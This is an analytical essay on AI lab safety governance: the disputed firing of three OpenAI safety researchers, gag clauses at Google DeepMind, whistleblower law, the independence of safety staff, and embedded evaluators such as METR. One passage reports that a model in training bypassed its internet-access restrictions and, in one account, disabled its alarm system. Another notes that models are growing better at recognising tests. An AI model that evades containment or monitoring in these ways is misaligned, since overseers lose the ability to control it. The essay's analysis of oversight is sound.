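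OpenAI replied on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). It called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, each of the three had broken its rules more than once and the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests contact with evaluators was only part of the complaint, so the reasons that Korbak, Balesni and Wang say they heard may be accurate but incomplete.

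Two weeks later, on 22 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). Neither OpenAI's public statement nor the researchers' letter mentions Signal.

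Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but people also use them to protect sensitive conversations from hackers. In this case, their deletion may have destroyed the best evidence for either side. OpenAI's treatment of other staff who used Signal would also be relevant, but nobody has published figures on it. Suppose that 100 employees had broken the same rule, 10 of them were outspoken about safety, and the company dismissed three, all from those 10. If it had chosen the three at random, the chance of that result would be 10/100 × 9/99 × 8/98, or about 1 in 1,350. That would suggest the company had singled out its critics, unless they had also shared more sensitive material.

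### What neither side has shown

OpenAI has not shown which rule each person broke, when the rule took effect or what harm followed. It could release the policies and their dates without revealing technical secrets. That would help settle whether the policies were clear, as OpenAI says, or still unfinished during the investigation, as the letter says. Korbak says OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing.

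The researchers have not proved their account either. They have not published any messages to METR, approvals from managers or Wang's request to IT, though they may no longer have access to these records or be free to release them. None of them responded to NPR's interview requests. METR should know what Korbak told it, but declined to comment on the dismissals.

Balesni goes further than the letter and says the stated reasons were a pretext. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. The public evidence doesn't establish this motive. OpenAI might have overreacted to minor breaches, or discovered serious ones that the three have played down. It might also have enforced a real rule more eagerly because the people who broke it were inconvenient.

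Critics point to the timing of the dismissals. On 12 September, Altman called employee-like access for outside evaluators "a great idea". About two weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord under which companies would work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The dismissals came two days after that, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), which Koch wrote with Alex Turner, the former DeepMind researcher, and Amber Scorah. They accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then punishing people for reportedly doing so. But a company can invite evaluators in and still insist on deciding which documents they see, so the charge is persuasive only if the three people dismissed stayed within what OpenAI had authorised, which is disputed.

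OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired Pavel Izmailov and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was on the Superalignment team. Silicon UK reported that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had removed anything sensitive from a planning document and sent it to three outside researchers for comment. He also said OpenAI had earlier warned him for giving board members a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that raising concerns led to his dismissal. His account closely resembles Balesni's, which could mean that OpenAI repeatedly punishes outside contact or that it has repeatedly failed to explain the limits on it.

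### The claimed chilling effect

Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals, and the way OpenAI talked about them, have made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outsiders. Wang wrote that anyone who did either "could be next, without being told why".

OpenAI could create a chilling effect even while acting in good faith. Suppose an evaluator talks with outside experts ten times a month, and one of those conversations breaks a company rule. If the rule is clear, she cancels only that one. If she can't tell which one the company would object to, she may cancel all ten, and OpenAI would lose nine useful conversations to prevent one harmful one.

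The evidence that this has happened is thin, because it comes mainly from three former employees. OpenAI could count the concerns that staff raised before and after October, and outside groups could count their contacts with OpenAI staff. Contacts with METR would probably have fallen anyway once the Hugging Face investigation ended, so a fair comparison would exclude that investigation.

OpenAI denied that it punishes objections. In a memo to staff on 7 October, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader also said the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations to bring in outside auditors as promised, preserve the ability to monitor models, and support open discussion with the wider safety field. The three had also requested written rules on outside contact, which would probably do more to reassure an anxious evaluator than another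 statement that the company values openness.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Within weeks, a dispute over contracts at Google DeepMind became public. Sofia Liguori, the engineer whose resignation over military work Biddle had reported in October, told the BBC that a clause in her contract barred her from criticising Google for life and that she had decided to ignore it. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), she was one of two DeepMind researchers who resigned over that work in October, and their resignations prompted British colleagues to check their own contracts, where some found the same clause.

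The Washington Post saw one of the contracts and reported the dispute on 3 November. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of employees had joined an internal discussion, where some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*. They wanted Google to remove it so that they could warn the public about AI risks. Nobody has disclosed how many people the clause covers.

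A Google executive told staff the company does not apply the restriction to former employees. Google also said it had recently dropped the post-employment ban from new contracts and that staff could report safety concerns internally, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). A spokesperson said Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", as quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. But the company left existing contracts unchanged.

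Staff were not satisfied with the assurance. One told the Post that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Google may not have got round to amending old contracts, but it could easily delete a clause it never intends to use. Until it does, former staff have to trust every future manager to keep an informal promise. Researchers have most to fear if they plan to say something that would make Google change its mind about enforcing the clause. The revised contracts also seem to leave current employees under the same restrictions, since Google removed only the part that applied after they left.

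### What whistleblower law covers

Whistleblower laws generally protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. They are poorly suited to AI safety because a lab can legally do many things that its own researchers consider reckless. For example, US federal law does not forbid a company from training a model whose reasoning nobody can read.

Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, so federal law now protects its employees from retaliation if they report suspected fraud against shareholders. An evaluator could use that protection if she reasonably believed that the prospectus misdescribed the company's safety tests, but not if it described them accurately and she only thought they were inadequate.

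The table compares the laws and the main federal bill that bear most directly on lab staff.

| Law or bill | What the employee must be reporting | Who can receive the report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues who can investigate |
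| Whistleblower Directive and AI Act (European Union) | A breach of EU law in the areas covered, including the AI Act | The employer, public authorities and, under certain conditions, the public |
| Employment Rights Act 1996 (United Kingdom) | A crime, a breach of a legal duty, or a danger to health or safety, among other things | The employer, designated regulators and, under stricter conditions, others |
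| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US federal bill) | A breach of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Managers, government agencies and Congress |

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Its whistleblower protection applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most evaluators should qualify, but someone who worked on pretraining, as Coxon did, might not.

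SB 53 also gives staff a reporting route that does not depend on the size of the danger. It requires large frontier labs to publish and follow a safety framework, and forbids them to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An evaluator can therefore report a breach of the act if a lab skips a test that its framework requires. The law now makes some policy–practice decoupling illegal, but it does little about means–ends decoupling, such as faithfully running a useless test.

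The act also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The company must also let staff report concerns internally and anonymously.

In the European Union, the AI Act makes more safety failures unlawful. Developers of the most capable general models must assess and reduce systemic risks, so reporting that a lab has not done this counts as reporting a breach. An employee can go directly to the authorities, and can also go public if earlier reports produced no proper response or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. Someone employed in California probably could not rely on these rules just because the lab sells its models in Europe.

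British law matters more to DeepMind's London staff. It can protect someone who reports a likely danger to health or safety even when nobody has broken a law, and it voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. Google could not use the lifetime clause to stop a former researcher from properly reporting such a danger. But she would have to meet extra conditions before going to a newspaper, and a general opinion that Google is reckless probably wouldn't be protected, so the clause could still deter much of the criticism that staff want to make.

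Congress has considered filling the gap in American law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, covering contractors as well as employees, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains some protections. The proposals were still pending when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed them in August.

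Grassley's bill would protect a warning about a "substantial and specific" danger even if the danger broke no law. That standard has protected federal government employees for decades, so courts would not have to invent its meaning. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether current law would have protected a hypothetical employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack and told a government body. SB 53 might not have, because the employee would have had to point to either a breach of the act or a danger that reached the catastrophic threshold. Grassley's bill would set a lower threshold and stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force retaliation claims into private arbitration.

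### Whether the law protects the three OpenAI researchers

On the known facts, Korbak, Balesni and Wang would struggle to claim whistleblower protection for communicating with outsiders. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said California law protects disclosures to government, law enforcement or people inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. METR and Greenblatt are private third parties. Bullock knew of no law that protected such disclosures and thought there probably shouldn't be one, according to Nolan. He also said this did not make the dismissals right, and he withheld judgement until more facts came out.

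Korbak and Balesni might have a better claim based on their internal work on keeping models monitorable. If either told a manager that losing monitorability created a specific danger of catastrophe, SB 53 could cover that report. He would then have to show that the report contributed to his dismissal. The letter describes no such report, and general advice to preserve readable reasoning probably would not be enough.

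Wang's case is different because opening an executive's email is not a disclosure. She would need to show that OpenAI was really punishing her for an earlier protected report. Grassley's bill would protect warnings about more kinds of danger, but it would not obviously help any of the three. Ordinary collaboration with METR, for example, would still not count as a protected report.

Congressman Greg Casar said that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers". The term may fit in its everyday sense if the three were telling outsiders about dangers the company wanted to hide, but they do not claim to have done that. They say they were doing authorised work, so the dispute is mainly about what OpenAI had allowed.

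Disclosures to expert nonprofits may also deserve protection. The "Right to Warn" signers wanted an independent organisation among the recipients because a regulator may not have anyone who can judge a technical warning quickly. But if employees could choose any group they trusted, secrets might reach people who could not keep them safe. A law could limit this risk by naming approved organisations and requiring them to protect what they receive. California's attorney general, who subpoenaed OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents in the week of the dismissals, is already a protected recipient. An evaluator in San Francisco is therefore safer reporting a danger to that office than to METR, even if METR would understand it sooner.

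## Professional independence of safety staff

Whistleblower law can help an evaluator only after her employer has punished her, and she may need years to prove why. In some other industries, people who check for danger have protection that works earlier. A financial auditor who doubts a company's accounts can refuse to approve them, and the company's managers have no authority to order her to sign. Almost no one on a frontier lab's safety staff has a comparable power to refuse approval.

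### What makes a safety job independent

Professional independence is authority that staff keep even when a manager is displeased with them, because it rests on a licence, a code of conduct, a legal duty or a separate reporting line. An evaluator is independent if a launch still needs her signature when the chief executive is furious with her, and he can't quickly replace her with someone more agreeable.

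Expertise does not guarantee a safety researcher's independence. Tomek Korbak knew enough about the Hugging Face attack to be METR's technical contact at OpenAI, but OpenAI still dismissed him, for disputed reasons. Good relations with a lab's leaders do not guarantee independence either, because they can end in a week, as Ilya Sutskever's did after the board crisis of 2023.

Seniority is more useful, but the company can take it away. OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry, who had led its Preparedness team, and his successor also left the post, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A very senior person may also have divided interests. In October 2024 Anthropic chose Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, to oversee its safety framework. Colleagues would find it hard to ignore him, but he owns a founder's shares and helps direct the research that the framework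 is supposed to restrain.

A professional licence protects independence mainly by making it pointless to replace the person who objects. If a company dismisses an auditor for refusing to sign, the next auditor has to apply the same standards and can lose her own licence by ignoring them. The risk of losing her licence also gives an auditor a reason to refuse, which partly offsets her fear of losing the client or her job. Safety evaluators at AI labs have no such licence, so if a lab reassigns one who objects, no professional body can discipline her successor for approving the same unfinished tests.

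### Auditors and reactor operators

The table compares lab evaluators with two American occupations that have more formal protection.

| | Auditor of a listed company | Senior operator of a nuclear reactor | Evaluator at a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses them? | A state accountancy board | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Nobody |
| Who can dismiss them? | A committee of independent directors | The plant's owner, but not for raising a safety concern | The lab, for any reason the law does not forbid |
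| Can they stop work? | No, but they can refuse to approve the accounts | Yes, by shutting down the reactor | Only if the lab's own rules allow it |

The OpenAI staff who can pause work when the company's new monitoring system raises an alarm have the power closest to a reactor operator's. But OpenAI gave them that power and can withdraw it.

Licences alone did not protect auditors' independence. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts in accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. When Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained, and Andersen took him off its Enron work. Andersen's auditors were licensed, but the firm was unwilling to lose Enron as a client. In response, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002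 gave independent directors, rather than executives, the power to hire and dismiss auditors, and restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the same client. Auditors also may not own shares in the companies they audit, whereas labs routinely pay their safety staff in shares.

Labs could copy one of the rules on auditors without waiting for a licensing system. An American listed company that changes its auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements about the accounts. The departing auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's description. Gizmodo has remarked on how often OpenAI loses the people who lead its safety work. If labs made a similar announcement whenever a head of safety left, outsiders would at least know which departures had followed an argument over a launch.

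The nuclear industry shows that even a regulator with the power to stop work may not use it in time. In autumn 2001, staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it for inspection by 31 December. The owner wanted to wait for a refuelling stop planned for the end of March, and the two sides settled on mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor vessel's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure, though no accident occurred. The commission's inspector general later concluded that the commission had agreed to wait largely to limit the owner's costs. The dispute was over a few weeks, much like the one between an evaluator and a launch team, and commercial considerations influenced it despite the licences and laws.

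It is also unclear what a licence for AI evaluators would certify. Auditors check accounts against a long written standard, but evaluators have no agreed procedure for showing that a model is safe. If a licensing board adopted today's tests as the standard, evaluators could follow it faithfully and still pass a dangerous model, which would be a case of means–ends decoupling. A code of conduct could be introduced sooner because it requires less scientific knowledge. It might require evaluators to list the tests they did not finish, and forbid them to sign off on work they had not seen or to own shares in a company whose models they approve. But without a licence to revoke, the body that issued the code could do little to an evaluator who broke it.

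### What university safety officers do

Formal authority also has to work among people who see each other every day. In *Governing the Gap* (2011), the sociologists Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey studied laboratory safety officers at an American research university. They describe officers who accepted that scientists would never follow every rule exactly and tried to keep them reasonably close. These officers asked open questions about how the work was done, listened to several people's accounts of a problem and arranged practical compromises, an approach the paper calls relational regulation.

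Huising's *To Hive or to Hold?* (2015) compares two kinds of safety professional. Health physicists, who deal with radiation, kept doing menial work in the laboratories, while biosafety officers passed such work to others. The scientists deferred more readily to the health physicists. The menial work gave the health physicists a reason to be in the laboratories, knowledge of what went on there, and some goodwill to draw on when they had to insist on something.

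An evaluator at a lab could gain influence in the same way. If she helps engineers repair a broken testing tool, they may tell her about a design change about three months before launch, when she would otherwise discover it only a week before. The repair may prevent more harm than the research that many evaluators would probably rather do with that time.

The university officers' informal approach had legal backing, however. Radiation and biological hazards are subject to binding rules, which could be enforced against a scientist who refused a compromise. Evaluators at AI labs often have no such rules to enforce when persuasion fails. Their compromises can also be riskier. A laboratory that stores a few bottles incorrectly can correct the mistake the following week, but a training run that is "reasonably close" to its containment rules may already have let a model escape.

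### Separate or integrated safety teams

OpenAI's repeated reorganisations have made the independence of safety staff a practical question about how their teams are structured. A separate safety team with its own head and budget can refuse to approve a launch without defying its own boss, but product teams may leave it out until the decision is nearly final, and a chief executive can dissolve it. An integrated team works inside research and product groups and sees problems while changes are still easy to make, but its members may answer to the person responsible for the launch date.

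A formally separate safety team can still depend on the programme it oversees, as NASA's did when the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003. The board that investigated the accident found that the shuttle programme funded the safety organisation, and that safety staff had been largely silent while engineers worried about damage to the wing. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be funded from NASA's headquarters, have no responsibility for the schedule or the programme's costs, and decide on every waiver of a technical requirement. A lab's equivalent would be a team with sole authority to excuse a model from a required test and a budget that the head of research could not cut.

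The right arrangement for a lab depends on how its safety work usually fails. Sometimes nobody with safety training learns of a danger in time. OpenAI's gaps in monitoring before the Hugging Face attack seem to be an example, and evaluators working alongside the engineers might have noticed them. In other cases, safety staff know what they need but managers refuse it, as with the Superalignment team's requests for chips. Working alongside engineers would not have helped that team, because it had already made its case clearly.

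Since both failures have happened at one company, a lab probably needs both structures. Large American banks work roughly this way. Traders and lenders are responsible for the risks they take, and a separate department checks those risks. The head of that department, the chief risk officer, must report to a committee of the board as well as to the chief executive. A lab could likewise put safety engineers in every product group and have a smaller team of evaluators report to the board. This would cost more, and people with the right skills are scarce. The two groups might also disagree about a model, but it would be better to find that out before a launch than after an accident.

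### David Robinson's essay on OpenAI

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026, thought the structure mattered less than the culture around it, and he considered the rules he had helped to write insufficient. His essay appeared in The Atlantic at the start of October. He had led the safety team's work on transparency, though some headlines called him OpenAI's head of safety. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models.

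Robinson praised his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, and did not accuse them of bad faith. He objected that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and was still relying on it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI's usual method is to release a model, see what goes wrong and repair it. Robinson argued that this guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures grow as the models do. A company can't plan to learn from an error that may be irreversible. Robinson cited Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier and had written that there was a real risk of an irreversible loss of control in the near future (凤凰网, 2026, *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相*).

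Robinson wanted labs to operate more like nuclear power stations, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Redundancy means having several safeguards that can each do the same job, so that a single broken part or human error does not cause a disaster. He also wrote that he had never had a colleague at OpenAI with safety experience from nuclear power, finance or airports, according to Il Post's *Cosa ha raccontato il responsabile della sicurezza di OpenAI* (2026).

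Suppose a lab has three safeguards against a model reaching the internet, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together once in a million attempts (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100). But if a single cause, such as a hurried change to the settings, disables all three once in 1,000 attempts, the model gets out about 1,000 times as often. Similarly, three reviewers who answer to the same vice-president and face the same deadline are closer to one safeguard than to three, so a lab can't have much redundancy without some professional independence.

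Robinson's example of a failed safeguard fits this concern. After OpenAI had tightened its security, a model in training bypassed its restrictions on internet access. Il Post reports that the model had disabled the alarm system and that a person noticed after three minutes. 凤凰网 reports instead that the alarm reached staff but an automatic shutdown failed. In both accounts, one safeguard failed and a person made up for it. If Il Post is right, the case is more troubling. Engineers can estimate how often a valve in a nuclear reactor sticks, and the valve won't switch off the alarm, but they can't assume that a capable model will leave its safeguards alone.

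Another weakness of the nuclear comparison is that nuclear power and aviation learned many of their rules from accidents, so their present caution comes partly from the trial and error that Robinson rejects. Reactor designers also know the physics of a meltdown, whereas Robinson says that the AI industry has not defined alignment and that models are getting better at recognising tests. He wants a new science of alignment before anyone builds much stronger models, and hiring people from the nuclear industry would not supply it. They could still bring useful habits that do not depend on understanding what happens inside a model, such as investigating near misses and refusing to start work until every safeguard is running.

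OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin notes that in the same week OpenAI shelved a launch of Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. This counts significantly in OpenAI's favour, since a company that only rushed from one launch to the next would not have done it. But the reply, as reported, covers safeguards and not Robinson's claim about who works there. OpenAI could easily test that claim by saying how many of its safety staff have worked in nuclear power, aviation or financial risk, as Robinson may not have met any who have.

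Robinson admitted that perhaps he should have stayed and fought for a different structure. He said he and his colleagues were so busy that they rarely had time to consider large changes, let alone make them. A separate reporting line is valuable partly because it gives somebody time to consider and make such changes.

### Board safety committees

A board committee is the nearest thing to independent authority inside OpenAI. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a university professor, not an OpenAI employee. When the company reorganised in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee would belong to the nonprofit and could order further safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed the release. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must also consider only the mission, not shareholders'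 profits. These terms give the committee outside backing that no evaluator has, because state officials relied on them in accepting the reorganisation and could object if OpenAI ignored them.

Whether the committee uses its authority depends on who sits on the board and what they are told. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported that Altman's allies had come to fill the board, and that an outside investigation of the allegations behind his brief removal in 2023 had produced no written report. Christiano's later appointment is some evidence that the board is not just Altman's allies, given what Christiano has written about losing control of AI. But one worried director can be outvoted, and all the directors rely heavily on managers for information.

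The committee can delay a launch over unfinished tests only if someone tells it that the tests are unfinished. Audit committees of companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange deal with this problem by meeting the auditors without executives in the room. A safety committee could do the same with evaluators before each major launch, and could require the company to get its consent before dismissing the head of evaluations. Evaluators could then report concerns to the directors without relying on their managers' goodwill.

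The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed tried to reach the committee from outside the company. Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, on the ground that all three "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". The Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders, so it can have expertise and seniority without being independent of management.

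### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator has access similar to an employee's but is paid by another organisation. The lab therefore can't fire her, though it may be able to end her placement. According to Japan Today, the White House accord that OpenAI signed in September also provided for outside evaluators, as a form of self-regulation in place of government rules.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October. OpenAI described agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in mid-November.

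| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six METR staff have access similar to an employee's | Each organisation works within an agreed scope |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | The assessors publish independently |
| Power to redact | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

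Anthropic's terms for METR look somewhat stronger, because broad access lets an evaluator find problems that nobody thought to include in the scope. OpenAI had earlier limited METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack to one week of events. But Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish, while OpenAI has brought in organisations with different specialities. A request for delay may also matter a good deal in practice, because a report that comes out a month after a launch can't affect the decision to launch.

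Anthropic likened the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside a large bank. The METR staff have similar access but less authority. Bank examiners work for a government agency that can order the bank to change its conduct, and the law entitles them to see the bank's records. METR can publish criticism but can't order Anthropic to do anything. Even bank examiners can get too close to the people they examine. Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said her superiors fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about the bank. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

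The evaluators also belong to the same small community as the people they assess. Korbak and colleagues mention that Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, was a founding member of Apollo Research. METR began inside a nonprofit that Christiano founded, and he now sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so OpenAI's main rival owns part of one of OpenAI's assessors. Such ties do not prove bias, and some assessors may have ties that favor opposite conclusions. The accounting profession would still forbid several of them, partly because the public must see an auditor as independent to trust the audit.

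### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in November 2026 is an early test of what outside reviewers add. METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Such acceleration is a danger sign because a lab whose models improve much faster has less time to study each one. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research. In a separate review, METR said Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

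An evaluator on Anthropic's staff might have reached METR's conclusion in August. She would have had to persuade the managers responsible for the report to change it, and if they had refused, the public would probably never have known. METR could publish its disagreement whether or not the managers were persuaded. Anthropic deserves credit for accepting terms that allowed this. The August report may have been honest, since acceleration is hard to measure and the company's staff could have read the same figures differently.

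Readers still can't check who was right because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible reason that a safety researcher might well support. But the redactions also removed the best evidence against Anthropic's own report, so it was hard to tell whether they served the public's interest or the company's. A government institute with access to the full text could at least tell the public whether the redactions were as narrow as Anthropic had promised.

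On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. The timing suggests that METR may have influenced the statement, though Anthropic could already have been preparing it. The company said it had relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Under its policy, an expected speed-up counts the same as an observed one, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met without accepting METR's view of what was already happening, and it had not accepted that view.

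METR corrected a description, which caused Anthropic some embarrassment and perhaps led it to take extra precautions. Delaying a launch by three weeks, however, would cost Anthropic revenue, and none of the announced terms lets an embedded evaluator insist on a delay.
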